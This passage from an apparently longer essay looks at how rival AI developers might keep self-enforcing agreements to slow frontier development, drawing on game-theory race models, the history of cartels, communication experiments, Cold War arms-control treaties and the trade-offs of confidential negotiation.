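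The required deposit rises quickly with the detection lag, because a cheating member earns more before it is caught and discounts the later loss more heavily. No deposit is needed at one month, but at six months the amount is about 87, or more than fourteen months' profit. Members that struggle to agree on a large deposit would therefore do better to spend money on faster detection first.

The calculation assumes that the deposit earns the member as much as the money would earn elsewhere. Cash locked up indefinitely at low interest is worth much less than its face value to an impatient company, so losing it deters less. A pledge of shares, or of equipment the company keeps using, would fit the assumption better.

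Economists call such a pledge a hostage. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, from credible threats, which are unilateral efforts to pre-empt an advantage. Both usually involve specialised investments that are hard to reverse. A developer makes a credible threat if it builds a huge data centre to discourage its rivals, but a credible commitment if it pledges that data centre as a guarantee of its own good conduct.

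*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) discusses how franchise chains deter owners from cheating. Travellers choose a restaurant by the reputation of the whole chain, so the owner of one outlet can save money by cutting quality while the others share the damage. A franchiser may therefore require owners to rent their land from it on short leases. An owner who cheats then has to move and loses any investment that cannot be moved. Williamson points out that terminating a franchise is a credible threat only if the owner would bear such a loss. It would not work if the owner could sell the outlet to the highest bidder. Likewise, expelling a developer from a joint body would deter cheating only if the developer had to leave something valuable behind.

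He also imagines a chain with no franchiser, because the founder has sold the rights outright to independent owners. The owners face the same temptation, so they hire an agent to inspect them all, and each posts a hostage. They do this voluntarily because each owner's business is worth more if the chain keeps its reputation. AI developers share a reputation in a similar way, since an accident at one could bring restrictions and public distrust on the rest. However, a company that could dominate the whole market has more to gain by cheating than a restaurant owner does.

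The party holding the hostage may keep it without good cause. For utilities that take payment in advance, Williamson suggests a specialised third party such as a regulatory commission. Developers would face the same risk if forfeited deposits went to the other members, because members would then profit from accusing one another. A neutral holder could send the money elsewhere, but the agreement would then no longer be purely self-enforcing, because an outsider would have to release the money and a member that contested the loss would probably go to court.

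An older model suggests that penalties can work even if joining is optional. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulated developers that copy successful strategies. Before each race, two developers could pledge to work safely, and the pledge took effect only if both made it. If one then broke its pledge, the other developer or an institution slowed it down. Developers that refused to pledge faced no penalty.

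In the model's main example, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. Private and collective interests then conflict when the chance of a disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. In this range, voluntary pledges with penalties produced more safe behaviour than penalties alone. At lower risk, pledges with penalties mostly left fast development undisturbed, which was better for everyone in the model. However, the developers could punish unsafe conduct from the previous round, so breaches did not stay hidden for long.

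### A race with a shared danger

So far, the danger of AI has affected only the value of p. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published twelve days after Amodei's September essay, makes that danger part of the race itself.

Two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed, and the level they have reached is the safety threshold. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below this threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the likelihood per unit of time, called the hazard, grows as the firm gets further ahead of the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at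 a lower rate β, so both earn more if both advance equally.

Under the racing strategy, each firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other at the threshold move forward at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races, and the leader eventually slows or pauses until the other draws level. The leader therefore has to give up its lead, which the public statements in favour of pacing rarely mention.

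A pair of strategies is stable if it forms an equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Which strategies are stable depends on the effective hazard, a single rate for how dangerous it is for both firms to race from the safety threshold. The last column gives the ranges for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Region | Effective hazard | What is stable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
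| Racing only | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Both | Between the two limits | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Pacing only | Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing | Above 1 |

When the hazard is low, both firms expect more profit from racing together than from pacing together, so neither wants to leave the race, though the public, which would also suffer from a disaster, might want them to. When the hazard is moderate, both would earn more if they both paced, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races. When the hazard is high, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, because the period of safety is worth more than the lost ground.

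In one of their examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle region. When two firms start level, each gets 0.40 per unit of its initial profit if both pace, but only about 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 if it races at once, but 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing and speeds up again once the rival has caught up. The leader loses only about 1.5 percent by slowing alone, but the gain of about 16 percent for each firm requires both to slow.

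Fudenberg and Koh find that rapid progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the threshold rises sooner and firms that pace along it can develop faster. But if the hazard starts at zero at the threshold and rises steadily with distance beyond it, a racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost at full speed. Faster safety progress then reduces the reward for racing, but it also reduces the danger, because racing firms pull away from the threshold only slowly. If crossing the threshold instead brought a fixed danger immediately, fast enough safety progress would remove the racing equilibrium. Money for safety research can therefore make an agreement easier to keep, but in the middle region the companies still have to move together from racing to pacing.

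The same compliance condition applies when firms can respond to each other's past conduct. They can sustain the agreement with a strategy in which both pace until one departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. If the hazard is low enough to make the threat of racing believable, this strategy works exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

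Frontier developers usually have more capable models inside the company than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys the model. A firm can then race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival can respond. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and the lag is six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed development, which its rival never closes, even if it starts racing when it finds out.

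In the middle region, joint pacing therefore holds only if the lag is below some limit. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is low, and can hold at any lag if the hazard is high. This suggests that developers could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. The evaluator shortens the lag only if the other members, and not just the developer's own board, hear what it learns.

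A delay in detecting cheating that is tolerable when a pause begins may become too long later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time the follower would need to catch up secretly falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months two years later. The countries can respond with more monitoring, but eventually it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In the paper's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumed values and describe countries, but companies that keep buying chips during a pause would face the same problem.

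Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out much that a board of developers would have to deal with. It has two firms, but at least five companies train frontier models. The safety threshold also moves by itself, but real developers do much of the safety research, so a pause could free people and computing power to move it faster. Both firms also know how large the hazard is, but a real chief executive who considers the danger small may sincerely believe that the industry is in the racing-only region while a rival believes the opposite. In the version with hidden models, an AI model creates danger only after deployment, unlike the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

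### How strong the temptation may be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the race among three labs. It covers what it calls the takeoff, the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future earnings of all three.

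When the labs race, they devote half of their computing power to this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint earnings would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6 percent. The racing figures are inputs to the model, which calculates how the common rule would change them. Gan took the inputs mostly from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and calls them illustrative. If racing carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule would lower it to about 4 percent.

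The labs race so hard for two reasons. Each lab considers only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest, and a month's delay improves its rivals' chances of winning the prize. A common rule avoids both effects because it is based on all the danger and slows every lab equally. Gan measures the difference by calculating how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard to be worth accepting. The required reduction is 33 times as large for a racing lab as under the common rule.

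A lab that cuts back alone achieves far less than the common rule. If a single lab reduces its capabilities research to the level the common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about 27 percent of the one the common rule brings. But the common rule is extreme, as it leaves only 0.06 percent of computing power for capabilities research. A rule that could delay the end of the period by at most twelve months is closer to what companies might accept, and it would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent.

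Gan concludes that the White House accord, which requires audits but does not limit speed, will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. The audits could reduce risk, though, by making labs put more effort into safety. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, and further if the labs did not respond by racing faster. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would reduce the chance to about 4 percent.

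The conclusion about the accord is convincing largely because it relies on so little of the model. An agreement that leaves speed to each company gives none of them a new reason to slow down. Gan's further claim, that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold either, is weaker. Each lab in the model picks one research share for the whole period, so its rivals cannot punish a breach, and a self-enforcing agreement depends on the threat of punishment. The result shows how much a lab would gain by breaking a pledge unpunished, and therefore how strong detection and penalties would have to be.

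Another way to weaken the temptation is to make a secret lead impossible. In Gan's model, when labs publish every capability finding immediately, none of them can get ahead, so they choose to slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

### Why the theory does not predict restraint

The most serious objection to all these models is that they allow too many outcomes. According to the folk theorem in game theory, almost any pattern of conduct can be an equilibrium of a repeated game if the players are patient, they detect cheating quickly, and each gets more than it could secure alone.

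Several outcomes can satisfy the compliance condition, and the condition does not identify the best one. With the earlier numbers, a discount factor of 0.9 and a one-month lag, permanent compliance is worth 60 to each member and breaching is worth 28, so the agreement holds. An agreement to comply for two months and race in every third would also hold, as it is worth about 48 at the start. Having no agreement would be stable too, because a member that expects the others to race earns 2 by racing and 0 by complying.

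The 2026 models have the same difficulty. In Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden capabilities, joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, even at levels of danger where pacing could also hold. Gan likewise finds that mutual racing remains possible between countries that could support a pause. The theory is therefore more useful for ruling agreements out than for predicting that they will hold. If δ^L is below the required fraction, this kind of agreement will fail unless members add a deposit, detect breaches faster or change the payoffs. If it is above, restraint is possible, but only if each member expects it from the others.

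Those expectations strongly affect the outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, in which each firm decides when to stop for good and suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria. If it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Musk's remark in September that research was unlikely to slow could lower this trust.

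When rival companies trust each other moderately, better monitoring does not always help. A company that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for confirmation instead of stopping first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough. Companies could avoid part of this problem by agreeing to stop on the same date, with inspectors already in place at each company.

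Someone still has to propose the date, and the others have to believe that everyone will keep to it. Members of real cartels have usually tried to settle such expectations by talking. A board could also vote, but a member that can leave will follow the result only if it is still better off complying than breaching.

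## How do small, repeated meetings of leaders compare with formal procedure?

A few leaders who meet often can reach agreements quickly and revise them when circumstances change. But personal contact alone seldom keeps rivals to their word for long. Many durable cartels also had written rules, regular sales reports and junior staff to check them. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came to trust each other, but under their 1987 missile treaty each country still stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

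### How long cartels last

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Most rich countries now forbid such agreements, so a member cannot sue a partner who cheats. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, note that even before the Second World War, when many international cartels were legal, their members generally assumed that no court would enforce the contracts. Cartels are the best-documented case of rivals keeping agreements without courts. They are an imperfect comparison for agreements to pace AI research, because a cartel makes its members richer from the start, while a company that slows its research may only lose money.

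Cartels often last for years, although many economists used to expect cheating to destroy them quickly. The average cartel in the survey lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample. About half broke up within five years, but between 12 and 37 percent lasted more than ten. By comparison, about 62 percent of new American firms between 1963 and 1982 left their industry within five years. Levenstein and Suslow also collected detailed histories of 19 industries with 50 separate cartel episodes. The average for these industries was 14 years, but the median was only six, because a few cartels lasted for generations. The De Beers diamond cartel, for example, first broke down after about a century.

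Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) later examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had successfully prosecuted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven.

None of these figures is a fair estimate for cartels in general. Investigators are unlikely to notice a cartel that collapses after a few months, so the samples contain too few early failures. But investigators ended most of the 81 cartels, and some of those might otherwise have run for many more years. Historians have a similar problem, because a cartel that kept good records is easier to study and was probably better organised than most.

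### What ends them

| How the cartel ended | Number of cartels | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities intervened without a voluntary amnesty application | 49 | 7.8 years |
| A member applied for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 years |
| Competitors outside the cartel grew | 7 | 6.4 years |
| Members cheated | 6 | 7.7 years |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 years |

Amnesty lets the first cartel member that confesses escape some or all of the punishment. Members often apply for it after a negotiation within the cartel fails. In February 2005, wax producers met at a hotel in Hamburg and could not agree on prices. Shell applied to the European Commission for leniency on March 17.

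Only six of the 81 cartels ended mainly because of cheating, although many others tolerated some of it for years. Cheating also ended fewer than one in ten of the 50 historical episodes, while new competitors ended just over a third and failed bargaining about a quarter. "Cheating and disagreement" account for as many as 59 percent of breakdowns in some of the older samples, but those samples count the two together.

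This corrects the compliance condition, which assumes that the members have already agreed on terms and that the terms stay suitable. Real cartels often had to change their terms because demand shifted or an outsider expanded. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6, for instance, rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel gave up the next year. A limit on computing power could become obsolete just as quickly if someone found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the chips. The developers would then have to renegotiate, and a group that already met every month would have an advantage over one that had to call a special conference.

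### What durable cartels had besides meetings

The members of all 81 cartels met face to face, although telephone calls and email were cheap and a meeting could be evidence against them. They evidently thought the meetings were worth the risk. But the sample cannot show how much the meetings helped, because it includes no cartel whose members didn't meet.

Levenstein and Suslow compared cartels organised in different ways and estimated how each feature changed the yearly risk of a "natural death". A cartel died naturally if it collapsed from within, including through an amnesty application, or because firms outside it grew. When a trade association helped run the cartel, the risk was about 22 percent of what it would otherwise have been. The number of members made no measurable difference.

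The largest reduction in risk came from agreeing in advance how to compensate members whose sales fell short. Cartels that did so had about one seventh of the risk. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer selling more than its quota had to slow down. If it was still well over its quota at the end of the year, it bought vitamins from the producers that had sold too little. The same rule covered a deliberate breach and an unexpectedly good year, so nobody had to prove bad faith. AI developers could similarly deduct a small overrun from a company's next allowance of computing power.

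Members who cheated faced the threat of retaliation in practically every cartel, but cartels that carried it out had about four times the risk of collapse. The punishment may not have caused the collapse, since members who already disagree about how to divide the market are more likely to punish one another. When the pipe producer Løgstør refused terms proposed by the industry leader, ABB, prices in major markets fell by 20 percent. The producers kept talking, though for a time only in groups of two or three.

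The good results for compensation should be read with similar caution. Members who can agree on a compensation scheme probably trust each other already, and that trust, rather than the scheme, may keep the cartel together. Zhou studied 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered since 1980, some of which exchanged sales figures and made payments based on them. Zhou initially found no significant relation between this practice and how long a cartel lasted. After a statistical correction for which cartels chose to adopt it, the results were consistent with longer survival. The difference may arise because the cartels with the most trouble also had the most reason to adopt a scheme.

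Patience also affected the risk of collapse. A cartel was about 3.4 times as likely to break up on its own if one of its members earned too little to cover its interest payments, presumably because that company needed money immediately. General interest rates had no measurable effect on the 81 cartels. However, Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* finds that the more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. A developer that is running out of cash may therefore be a poor partner for a long pause, even if its chief executive is sincere.

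Small groups are easier to run without an organisation, but they do not always last longer. In one American sample, 64 percent of cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52 percent of smaller ones. The large cartels could last because somebody else handled their administration. In international cartels of the 1990s with more than about six firms, an industry association or a government always played a key role. At least five companies train frontier models, so a club of their chief executives would already be close to that size.

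Even in smaller groups, the leaders usually delegated the routine work. Executives of the citric acid producers, whom colleagues called "the masters", settled the outline of their agreement in the early 1990s. More junior managers, "the sherpas", exchanged sales figures every month and compared each company's total with its quota at the end of the year. About forty American makers of electrical equipment had a similar arrangement in the 1950s. For switchgear, which customers bought often and in small amounts, the sales managers used a formula that chose a new winning bidder every two weeks. They could not do this for turbine generators, because a single order might make up a company's sales for the year, so they had to hold regular talks about those orders.

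Training runs for frontier models are large, infrequent and different each time, which makes them more like turbine generators than switchgear. Developers could use a fixed rule for monthly reports of computing power, but they would probably need to discuss individual models.

Cartels also took time to learn what worked. Swedish brewers negotiated for about a decade, mostly without success, before they formed a cartel with better means of control in 1894. Their next one, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years. By then their association had salaried officials and could supervise its members, which earlier associations could not do. A first joint body of AI developers could fail for the same reason and still make a later one easier to set up.

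### Weekly meetings at the Sugar Institute

In 1928, fourteen companies that refined nearly all of America's cane sugar formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute. It operated until 1936, when the Supreme Court largely upheld a ruling against its practices. In *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin (2001) used surviving detailed notes on its weekly meetings to study what the refiners discussed.

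The Institute wrote rules that made all refiners' terms of sale alike, but it did not fix prices or output. Suppose one refiner offers free delivery, another gives a discount to large buyers and a third lets customers pay late. Each may be charging less than its published price, but its rivals would struggle to prove it. If all three must publish their prices and sell on identical terms, any price cut is easy to see. Under the Institute's rules, refiners had less reason to cut prices, and prices rose.

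No code could cover every case, so the refiners used their meetings to interpret and adapt the rules. When some found new ways to cheat, the group wrote new restrictions. A member could also explain an unusual sale to the others before they mistook it for a breach. If a rival accused a member of a breach, the Institute worked rather like a court, where the accused company could dispute the facts or argue that the rule did not apply.

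The refiners did cheat, but outside the South the others ignored the breach or matched it, for instance by offering the same discount, rather than abandon the agreement. According to Genesove and Mullin, retaliation stayed limited partly because of the refiners' contracts with selling agents. Quick matching also removes most of the reward for cheating. If rivals copy a refiner's discount within a week, that refiner gains at most a week of extra sales, and the rest of the agreement can continue.

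The same response would work less well against a secret training run, because the cheating developer might have a finished model by the time the others discovered it, and they could match it only by starting long runs of their own. Developers could still copy the Institute's practice of explaining ambiguous conduct in advance. A company about to use far more computing power than usual for a scientific project could tell the others why and let an evaluator confirm it.

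### Experiments on talking and punishing

Researchers can partly avoid the problem of unrepresentative cartels by setting up groups themselves and deciding which groups may talk. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) gave groups of eight students a shared resource that resembled a fishing ground. In each round, every student divided 25 tokens between a safe investment and the resource. The resource paid well only when the group's total investment in it was low, but each student could gain by investing more than the others.

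Some groups could discuss the game face to face, and in some groups the students could pay a fee to fine one another. The table shows what the groups earned from the resource as a share of the highest possible profit.

| Condition | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion or fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussions | 73% | 73% |
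| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines that the researchers imposed | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, with fines that the group adopted | 93% | 90% |

Meeting repeatedly worked much better than meeting once, which supports the case for regular talks between leaders. Fines without discussion made the students use the resource more carefully, but the fees and fines cost more than this gained, so these groups ended up with less than groups that had neither discussion nor fines. The best results came from groups that agreed on a plan and on the fines for breaking it. About 4 percent of their decisions broke the agreement, compared with 42 percent in groups that had one discussion and decided against fines. However, the groups chose for themselves whether to adopt fines, so those that did may have been more cooperative to begin with.

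*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results from other experiments, using games in which private and group interests conflict. On average, communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect in psychology. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. Communication also helped more in larger groups.

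Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, tested a setting closer to a cartel. Participants ran competing firms in markets of two, four, six or eight, and the lowest price won the customers. In some rounds, the firms could send each other typed messages. Messaging raised profits in markets of every size, but most in medium-sized ones. Pairs often kept prices high without messages, while the largest groups found cooperation hard even with them. Participants used the messages to agree on prices and settle disputes, and many groups kept prices high after the researchers turned messaging off.

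AI developers are about as numerous as the medium-sized groups in these experiments, so they might benefit a good deal from talking. But the participants risked small sums, and because they received results after every round, they learned at once when someone undercut them. A developer might need months to discover a secret training run. The experiments are good evidence that discussion helps people choose a common plan and weaker evidence that it would restrain a company that could hide a breach.

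### Trust and inspection between Reagan and Gorbachev

Reagan and Gorbachev are the usual example of personal trust leading to an agreement. They first met in Geneva in November 1985 and again in Reykjavik in October 1986, where they discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. The Reykjavik talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on Reagan's planned missile defences to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. But the two sides had come much closer on other points. Their experts had worked through the night between the summit's two days on limits for long-range weapons, much as the sherpas of the citric acid cartel handled the details for their superiors.

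In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped making a deal on medium-range missiles conditional on a settlement about missile defence. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by the 1991 deadline.

Neither leader relied on the other's word. The treaty let both countries visit listed bases at short notice and watch missiles being destroyed. American inspectors also worked outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. At the signing, Gorbachev complained that Reagan repeated the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" at every meeting.

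Trust still helped, probably by making each leader more willing to begin talks that could embarrass him at home and to believe that the other wanted an agreement rather than a propaganda victory. Inspections then made it matter less whether that belief was right. The leaders also had other reasons to agree, since the Soviet economy was struggling and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons. One treaty is not enough evidence to separate the effect of these reasons from the effect of the meetings.

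### Can leaders judge each other in person?

In *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2013), Marcus Holmes argues that meeting in person helps leaders understand one another's intentions, because people do this partly by simulating those intentions in their own brains. He bases this on research into mirror neurons, cells that are active both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing. On this account, expressions and gestures give a leader information that is missing from a letter and hard to fake. This would help explain why Reagan and Gorbachev changed their minds about each other after years of hostile messages between their governments.

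The biology is uncertain. In *The Myth of Mirror Neurons* (2014), the neuroscientist Gregory Hickok disputes that mirror neurons are how people understand actions. Holmes could be wrong about the cells and still be right about meetings, but people are also poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. They were right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of them were watching strangers, often on video, so a leader who has met a counterpart ten times may do better.

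Some meetings between leaders have led to treaties, while others have misled a leader or worsened relations. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote that he seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Germany occupied Prague six months later. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev met in Vienna in June 1961 and parted on worse terms, and East Germany began building the Berlin Wall that August. People who argue for personal diplomacy mostly cite summits that led to treaties. A fair test would also include the many meetings that led to nothing, including those that few people remember.

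Another difficulty for AI developers is that a sincere leader can be wrong about his own company. Nobody suggests that Altman wanted OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July. A rival who had dinner with him the week before could have judged his intentions correctly and still learned nothing about the danger of such an attack.

### What formal procedure adds

An agreement that depends on personal trust is at risk when one of the people who made it leaves. A successor may not know what their predecessor promised informally, or may see no reason to keep the promise. Altman's brief dismissal in 2023 showed how suddenly a leader can leave, and Hassabis stopped running Google's AI efforts the month after he proposed an industry body.

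A written agreement commits the organisation, whoever leads it. When Reagan left office in January 1989, much of the destruction under the missile treaty was still to come, and his successor continued it. After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over its obligations, which they could do because the treaty set them out in writing. A private understanding between two leaders would have been much harder to pass on to four governments.

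A change of leader can also restore cooperation. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation through Agent-Specific Punishments*, argue that countries can refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated and resume with the next one. If voters or colleagues know this, they have a reason to remove a leader who cheats. A joint body could likewise readmit a developer that had replaced the executives responsible for a breach, but it would need a record of what those executives had promised and done.

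Written rules also help new members. A company that wants to join a group of friends has to learn what they expect of it, and the friends can change those expectations or keep it out. Published conditions for entry give the company terms it can cite. They also make it harder for the founders to use the group against newcomers, as Gomez fears the American developers will. Formality doesn't guarantee fairness, though, because the founders usually write the conditions.

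Disputes over what an agreement means are perhaps the strongest reason for formal procedure. Under Alaga and Schuett's proposed scheme, a developer must pause work on models "similar" to one that has failed a test. Two chief executives might sincerely disagree about whether their models were similar, and each would have a large financial interest in his own answer. If the rules specify who decides and by when, the dispute can end without either executive giving in. The missile treaty created a Special Verification Commission where the parties could raise questions about compliance.

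That commission could discuss a dispute but not impose an answer. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the commission did not resolve the dispute. The right to inspect had expired in 2001, though inspections of listed sites might not have settled the question. The United States left the treaty in 2019. Formal procedure had kept the agreement going for more than thirty years, through several changes of leader, but it could not make either country stay.

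### What formality costs

Despite these advantages of written agreements, governments often choose informal ones. Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, explains that informal agreements are quick, easy to change and less conspicuous. They usually don't need a vote in parliament. Leaders also stake less of their reputation on them, which makes them easier to accept and abandon.

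The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons through both formal treaties and informal promises between leaders. Talks on medium-range missiles began in 1981 and took six years to produce a treaty. In September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and he invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev replied with similar promises eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and a long negotiation might have come too late. But the promises included no inspections, so when American officials later said that Russia had not kept all of its promises, outsiders had no agreed way to check.

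Putting an agreement in legal form does not give the parties a reason to comply. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on long-range weapons in 1979, but the US Senate never approved it. Both countries still kept broadly to its main limits for several years, as long as each preferred that to an unrestricted build-up. In 1986, President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the limits.

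*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) shows that agreements vary in how legally binding they are, how precise their terms are, and whether the parties have given somebody else the authority to interpret and apply them. Hard law is strong in all these respects, while soft law is weaker in at least one. Hard law makes promises more credible and disputes easier to settle, but it takes longer to negotiate and the parties give up more control over their own affairs. Soft law suits parties who need to compromise or who do not yet know how a rule will affect them.

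By this measure, the White House accord is very soft. The December deadlines made parts of it more precise, but it is still voluntary, and no common body has the authority to interpret it.

The softness is partly reasonable, because nobody knows yet which controls will prevent another incident like the one in July. Abbott and Snidal argue that parties can use soft law to learn about a problem before they commit further. The first audits could serve this purpose if the companies share the results with one another. The companies would then have to agree on exact requirements, but by that point each would have a fairly good idea of whether it could meet them.

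## Does confidentiality help negotiators agree, and what does it cost?

Negotiating in private generally helps rivals agree, because negotiators can offer concessions and change their minds without their own side watching. But it also lets them make a deal at the expense of people outside the room, who may later refuse to cooperate.

### Why negotiators concede more in private

Most negotiators represent voters, shareholders or members who cannot easily judge their performance. The head of an AI company might be willing to accept a limit on computing power if rivals let inspectors in. If he offers this in public, his investors learn that he was ready to give up growth, and rivals may treat the offer as a starting point and ask for more. In private, he can ask what the others would give in return and drop the idea if they offer too little. He can also admit that his company's safety tests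 are months behind schedule, which he would be unlikely to tell customers.

*Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage, 2004) uses a game-theoretic model to compare public and private bargaining. In public, representatives may take uncompromising positions to show loyalty to the people they represent, even at the risk that the talks collapse. Publicity helps those people control their representatives but can keep them from getting a good agreement.

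Whether investors should prefer private negotiations depends on how likely their chief executive is to put personal reputation first, and on how bad a deal that could lead to. Suppose a compromise is worth 10 to the company, while holding out for better terms has an even chance of bringing 14 or nothing, an average of 7. In public, the chief executive holds out to reassure investors. In private, a loyal chief executive takes the 10, but one who mainly wants to be admired as a peacemaker might accept a deal worth only 6, and the investors would never learn that better terms were available. Investors should still prefer private talks unless they think the chance of having such a chief executive is above 75 percent. If the bad deal would lose the company 10, they should prefer public talks once that chance passes 15 percent.

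Negotiators may also want to look skilful. In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, Fingleton and Raith model negotiators who differ in how well they can judge what the other side wants. When their employers can watch, the less able ones bargain more aggressively to hide their lack of skill.

Publicity can still benefit one side. *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* describes a group that can watch its negotiator's talks and end them at any point. This gives the other party more reason to accept an early offer, so the group's negotiator can demand more. Shareholders or voters might therefore prefer open talks, even if private ones would be more likely to produce a deal that suited everyone.

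### Arguing and bargaining

Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, distinguishes two ways people try to reach agreement, which are arguing, where they persuade each other with reasons, and bargaining, where they exchange threats and promises. Privacy makes both easier. When nobody outside will hear about it, people are less embarrassed to give in to a good argument, but also less embarrassed to make a threat.

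In public, people tend to give unselfish reasons even for selfish claims. *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) gives the example of electoral laws. Large parties usually favour majority voting because it gives them more seats, but they say the country needs stable government. Small parties favour proportional voting and talk about fair representation. Elster calls this the civilising force of hypocrisy, because people who have to invent a public reason may also have to moderate their demands to fit it. An AI developer could say in private that it would block every safety test its next model might fail, but it could hardly announce this in public.

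*Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, an experiment by Agranov and Tergiman, suggests that competition affects how people use privacy. When participants had to compete, they sent private messages to win favours from whoever held power, and made backroom deals. Without competition, they chose to talk in public and shared the gains more equally. Making all messages public also led to more equal results in the competitive version.

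AI developers are competitors, so private messages between two of them could cause the same trouble. But the experiment concerned secrets that some group members kept from the others. A joint body could close its meetings to outsiders and still require members to make their offers in front of the whole group.

### Philadelphia, 1787

Delegates from twelve American states met in Philadelphia in May 1787 to reform the weak national government. In the first week they agreed not to repeat outside the hall anything said there. James Madison told Thomas Jefferson that the rule would protect "unbiased discussion" and keep misconceptions from spreading, according to History News Network's *The Enduring Suspicion of Secrets in American Politics*.

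Madison later argued, in a passage Elster quotes, that if the delegates had taken positions in public, they would have felt obliged to defend them for the sake of consistency. In secret, each stayed "open to the force of argument". The delegates did change their minds often. They first voted to let Congress choose the president, went back and forth over several alternatives, and didn't settle on a system of electors until September.

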